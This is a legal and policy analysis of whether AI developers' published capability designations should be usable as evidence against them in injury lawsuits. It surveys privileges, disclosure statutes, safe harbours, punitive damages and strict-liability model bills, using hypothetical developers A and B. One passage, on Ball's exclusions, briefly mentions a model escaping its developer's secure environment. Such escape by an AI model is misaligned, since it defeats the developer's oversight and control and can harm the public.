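Lawsuits may eventually produce more direct evidence. In California's case, the state can ask for earlier drafts of OpenAI's designations. If an evaluator wrote "meets the threshold" and the published version read "cannot rule out", the state would want to know who changed it. If a lawyer did, OpenAI will probably claim that the advice is privileged.

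## Legal protections for candid designation

If OpenAI's lawyers did rewrite its designations, attorney-client privilege would protect their advice but not the test results behind the drafts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers, but that the other side can still ask those employees about the facts. A company also cannot claim privilege over what it has published. A legislature that wanted developers to speak more openly would need a different protection, and governments have tried several in medicine, aviation and computing.

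A legal protection for candid designation is useful only if it leads developers to disclose more, and so far there is little evidence that lawsuits are keeping them from disclosing. The people a developer injures also usually lose whatever evidence or money the developer gains from the protection. Competitors are a further complication, because a protection might keep Developer A's announcement out of A's own trial but let people harmed by Developer B's model use it against B, or it might keep the announcement out of both trials.

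### Keeping self-criticism out of court

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of staff meetings reviewing a patient's death. He thought doctors would stop criticising each other frankly if plaintiffs could read what they said. Some courts later extended this into a self-critical analysis privilege for companies that examine their own failings, but most have been reluctant to apply it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the records of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them, even assuming the privilege existed. It reasoned that companies review safety before accidents anyway, to avoid both accidents and lawsuits. It also thought the privilege could cover only documents the company had kept confidential.

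A's announcement of 1 March fails both conditions, because A had commercial reasons to test its model and published the announcement. A's internal evaluations are confidential, but they fail the first condition because A had the same commercial reasons to run them. The privilege is weaker still in the state courts hearing the main cases against OpenAI. California and Florida do not let judges create new privileges, and a California appeals court rejected this one for that reason in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

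Congress gave hospitals much stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that learns from errors at many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain the analysis for a lawsuit or use it as evidence. The privilege does not cover original records or information that a hospital collects for other purposes, so patients can still obtain their medical records and question the doctors. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover incident records that state law required hospitals to keep.

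A similar privilege could help AI developers share candid accounts of near misses with each other, and victims would still have the usage logs and test results. But it would suit designations badly, since hospitals get the privilege in exchange for keeping their analyses confidential, and a designation is useful because everyone can read it. The reasoning in *Charles* would also leave a large gap in the privilege, because SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

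Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an air accident in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The Board applies this rule only to its final report, which includes its opinion on the probable cause. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports, and may question the investigators about what they saw but not about their opinions.

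This bar applies to every defendant, so the family cannot use the report against the airline or the engine maker. A similar law for AI would protect A and B equally. It would cover an official inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack, or a government institute's tests of a model, but not what A wrote about its own product.

Congress can impose such bars on state courts too. Local governments have to compile accident data to get federal money for fixing dangerous roads, and they worried that injured drivers would use the data against them, so Congress made it inadmissible in damages suits. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at a junction in Washington state challenged the bar. The US Supreme Court upheld it because Congress could reasonably expect local governments to collect data more diligently if it could not be used against them in court. But the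 court read the bar narrowly, so accident reports that the sheriff had collected for police purposes were still available from the sheriff.

The closest precedent for protecting a designation is the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Customers and other companies needed to know which systems were at risk, but lawyers worried that plaintiffs would use any such statement in a lawsuit. Under the Act, a company could label a written statement about its systems a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure". A plaintiff could not then use the statement against the company to prove the truth of its contents. Judges could lift the protection for bad faith or fraud, and it did not apply to public authorities enforcing the law.

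The Act also made it harder to sue a company over an inaccurate statement. The plaintiff had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew the statement was inaccurate, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy. A similar rule would lower an AI developer's legal risk when it announces that a model falls below a threshold.

The 1998 Act's bar on using a statement to prove its own truth would help A much less. A's "cannot rule out" is weak evidence of what the model could do, and the victims mainly want it to show what A knew. The Act's wording did not prevent that use. The bar would have done more for OpenAI's unqualified statement that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It protected only the company that made the disclosure, so a competitor would have had to rely on the ordinary hearsay rule. Few important systems failed in January 2000, so it is hard to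 tell how much the protection achieved.

### Reporting without extra liability

The EU gives companies a weaker assurance when they report cyber incidents. The NIS2 Directive, its main cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, banking and cloud computing, requires a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under Article 23, "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability".

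Under Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 Directive, the "mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability. The company is still liable for the incident it reports, and Article 23 does not stop anyone from using the report's contents as evidence. The rule therefore leaves victims' claims intact but gives almost no protection to a company that fears what its report will reveal. The directive covers cloud and data-centre providers but does not list AI developers as such, so many designations would fall outside it even if a designation counted as an incident.

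Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly recognise, in the introductory part of its safety chapter, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is weaker than Article 23 because the Code is voluntary and does not bind courts in how they weigh evidence. An American plaintiff would also not need an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code's assurance covers only incident reports, not designations. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. On 1 March, A was warning of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. A would have put the same doubts in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office before release, but the assurance does not cover that report either, even though the warning might have prevented an injury.

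California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and exempts those reports from public records requests. A plaintiff can still ask for the developer's copy. The exemption does not cover capability designations, because reaching a capability threshold is not on the Act's list of incidents.

### Immunity in exchange for oversight

A legislature could also leave designations admissible but limit the developer's liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written by Dean Ball when he was a fellow at the AI policy organisation Fathom, proposes that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would have a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people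 caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew its certification.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the government revoke the licence of a body that neglects its duties, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a body that also certified careless ones.

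Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He adds that jurors have no expertise in AI, and that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most to blame. He also argues that the tort system is wasteful, because only about half of the money paid reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

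The phone comparison is weakest for models that a developer has designated. A designation identifies a particular danger in a particular product, and the developer is better placed than anyone else to reduce it. Phone companies do not test whether their networks could help a novice make a weapon, announce that they cannot rule it out, and add filters to block the relevant calls. The vaccine comparison is also incomplete, since the vaccine scheme pays the people whose right to sue it restricts, but Ball does not propose a fund for victims of AI misuse.

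If A had been certified on 1 March, the victims of its model could not recover damages for ordinary carelessness. They would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and A's designation would be among their best evidence because it shows that A knew of the danger while its identity checks were unfinished. The safe harbour would therefore make the designation irrelevant in most cases but very important in the few that could still proceed. If B had not joined the safe harbour, the victims of its model could sue B as before, regardless of A's candour.

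Ball excluded harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as when a model escapes from its developer's secure environment. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall within that exclusion. He also suggested weaker versions of the bargain. The safe harbour could cover only harms below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

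California's SB 813 originally included protections of this kind but lost them on the way to enactment. The March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private organisation had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the summaries of successive versions, shows that the presumption covered claims for personal injury and property damage if the model was certified at the time of the injury. Legislators later deleted the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

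Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The Act creates a system of independent verification organisations, which are expert auditors that a state agency will approve. The agency must develop its approval criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. Under section 8898.4, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

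No immunity or presumption survived in the Act. If A hires an approved auditor, it can ask the jury to treat the audit as a sign of care, much as any company can point to industry custom. The clause mentions the fact that an audit took place, so A may still need the auditor to testify about the findings, and the victims can ask why the audit missed the unfinished identity checks. The Act does not make an audit report confidential or privileged. It creates no liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so B's victims can still offer such a failure alongside other evidence.

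Fathom had worried about jurors having to decide whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, but it also accepted that plaintiffs should be able to have their cases heard in court. The enacted version protects plaintiffs' access to court but does very little to address the concern about jurors.

Ball later drafted a federal bill without a safe harbour. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. The bill would treat the first time a model reaches a danger threshold in its developer's framework as a critical safety incident. Large developers would have to set deadlines in their frameworks for reporting such incidents, so designations would fall under the same reporting system as accidents.

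The draft would also protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a developer must submit to a federal agency. A court could order their disclosure only under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. This would keep A's detailed test results from the press and from B, but A's victims could still use them. Judges often treat trade secrets in much the same way already. The provision would not protect a designation that A had published.

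### Making silence expensive

A legislature could instead penalise developers that do not disclose. Ramakrishnan suggests damages beyond compensation for a developer that loses a tort suit after failing to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. A developer could also owe these damages if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for not having hired them.

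The extra damages would have to be large, because a developer that hides an incident may never face a lawsuit. Suppose a careless developer causes $100 million of harm. If it discloses the incident, the victims have an 80% chance of tracing the harm to the developer and winning, and if it says nothing, the chance is 20%. Disclosure costs the developer $80 million on average, while silence costs $20 million. To make silence cost as much as disclosure, a court would have to award $400 million whenever the victims of a hidden incident won.

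That exceeds the victims' losses by $300 million, which is three times their compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more would seldom be constitutional, so this award might survive. If silence cut the victims' chance to 5%, the extra payment would have to be fifteen times their compensation, and a court might well strike it down. Penalties imposed after a lawsuit are therefore least effective for the incidents that are easiest to hide.

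Ramakrishnan's disclosure penalty covers harmful incidents, not the results of capability tests, so developer B would not owe it for keeping quiet about a worrying biology test in May. Another of his proposals would apply to B. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not used a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, it could owe extra damages, and its officers and directors could be personally liable. The missing precaution would have to be a plausible cause of the harm.

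A's filters were running three months before B released its model, so B's executives would have a strong personal reason to copy them. B's victims would still have to prove negligence first, and B would argue that the two companies were not comparable. The proposal depends on what A did, so the victims could rely on A's filters without using A's designation as evidence. A would lose nothing by having announced the filters. But A could owe the same penalty if another developer had finished its identity checks by September.

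Once one company adopts a precaution, other developers could find it expensive to omit, even if it was a poor use of money. Another developer might have spent the same sum on a better safeguard of its own. Legislators could reduce this problem by excusing a developer that had tested an alternative and found that it worked at least as well.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to damages would be enough. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose and might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and that empower private experts or officials to check this work before anyone is hurt. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal for regulating AI by building on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet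 emerged. He now thinks they are emerging.

In a 2025 essay written with Ball, he suggested that regulation could require developers to disclose when especially risky capabilities had "plausibly emerged". Such a rule would cover doubts like A's as well as firm findings. It would also help B's victims more than any use of A's words could, because B would have to test its model and publish the result. The victims could then use B's designation against it as a party statement. The victims of both models would keep their evidence, and a developer could not escape the rule by saying nothing.

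Even with mandatory testing, a developer could run a weak test or describe the result vaguely, and an inspector would need enough skill to notice. The developer might also write more defensively if it knew that both the inspector and future opponents in court would read its report.

### Liability without fault

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for states, would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models caused. The bill comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The bill's main claim would not require proof of fault, so the developer's knowledge would matter less. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage.

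If the September attacks were that large, the victims of both models could win without proving that either developer was careless or knew anything. A's announcement would no longer hurt it on that question, and its filters would not help it. But the victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A designation would remain useful evidence of what the model could do, although a precautionary one would be as weak on this point as it is now.

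The bill covers only models capable of causing harm on this scale, so a designation could help show that it covers a particular model. This would matter mostly at the start of a lawsuit, because victims who prove that a model caused 100 deaths also prove that it was capable of causing them.

Knowledge would still matter in two situations. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the bill makes it liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm. A designation would be strong evidence that harm was foreseeable, and A's announcement could help show what B should have foreseen if B published its weights. The bill also preserves existing claims, so victims could sue for negligence and ask for punitive damages. A's executives would still have a reason to worry about what their designation revealed.

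Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability does not reward care when a company faces bankruptcy, and this applies to the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it under strict liability, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. The objection is weaker for harms near the bottom of the bill's range. At $13 million a life, 100 deaths amount to $1.3 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

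A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable models as products, and courts would consider a developer's testing and safeguards when deciding whether a model was defective. A developer would have to keep its test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case, which would remove much of the advantage of not writing things down. A designation would remain fully admissible, and a developer would be liable for failing to warn about a risk it knew of.

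### A narrow rule for the March designation

None of these devices would keep A's announcement of 1 March out of its victims' case without also taking away much of their right to compensation. A narrower rule could borrow from the 1998 Act and extend the bar to what the developer knew. It might read:

> In a civil action for damages, a capability designation that a developer published before the injury is not admissible against that developer to prove what its model could do or what the developer knew. This rule applies only if the developer accurately summarised the test results behind the designation when publishing it. A court may admit the designation to contradict a witness or, if the developer disputes which safeguards it had promised, to prove what they were. This rule does not protect test results, internal records or testimony, and does not apply when a public authority is enforcing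 the law.

A would qualify if its announcement had included an accurate summary of its biology tests. The missing identity checks would not disqualify it, because the rule protects the statement and does not cover A's failure to carry out the checks it promised. A could keep the designation from the jury altogether by conceding that its framework had required the checks since 1 March. If an executive testified that nobody at A had imagined such an attack, the victims could read the announcement to the jury.

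| What the victims want to prove | A's designation in a suit against A today | In a suit against A under the rule | In a suit against B, with or without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could help a novice | Admissible but weak | Inadmissible | Usually hearsay |
| The developer knew of the danger | Admissible and strong | Inadmissible unless a witness denies it | Admissible to show that B had a warning |
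| The developer promised safeguards | Admissible | Admissible if A disputes the promise | Not relevant |

The victims of A's model would lose the announcement, a free, dated document in A's own words. They would instead need A's test records and safety committee minutes, which they could get only through discovery, and an expert to explain them. A large group with experienced lawyers could manage this, but one injured person might not find a lawyer willing to pay for it. In Florida, victims might also have to wait longer to claim punitive damages without the announcement as early evidence.

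Even without the announcement, the jury would hear that A switched on biology filters on 1 March, and most jurors would guess why. The rule would therefore hurt the victims' case less than it seems to, but it would also protect A less.

Suppose a claim is worth $100 million, and a rule excluding the developer's designation from evidence cuts the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 30%. The expected value of their case falls by $10 million, and a settlement would probably fall by about as much. If the developer would have published nothing without the rule, the victims are no worse off, since they would never have had the designation. But if nine developers in ten would have published anyway, nine in ten groups of victims lose $10 million in expected value to protect a statement the developer would have made without the rule.

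Large developers in California cannot stay silent under SB 53, so the rule's main benefit would probably be plainer wording. A might write that it thought the capability 70% likely instead of saying that it could not rule it out, which would give governments, customers and B much more information. Nobody knows whether developers would respond this way. The condition about accurate summaries could also cause disputes. Lawyers might argue for months over whether A had described its tests fairly before the judge decided what the jury could see.

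B could also fairly complain that its victims could tell their jury that A's announcement had warned B, while the jury in a case against A might never hear of the announcement. If A's and B's victims sued together, the announcement would be admissible to show what B knew but not what A knew, so a judge would probably have to hold separate trials.

A narrower protection would bar the designation only as evidence for punitive damages. Victims could still use it to prove that the attack was foreseeable and to recover their full losses, and the developer's internal records could still expose it to punitive damages. The court would have to address punitive damages in a separate stage of the trial, where the judge would tell the jury not to count the designation against the developer. Jurors might find that instruction hard to follow after hearing the designation read aloud in the first stage.
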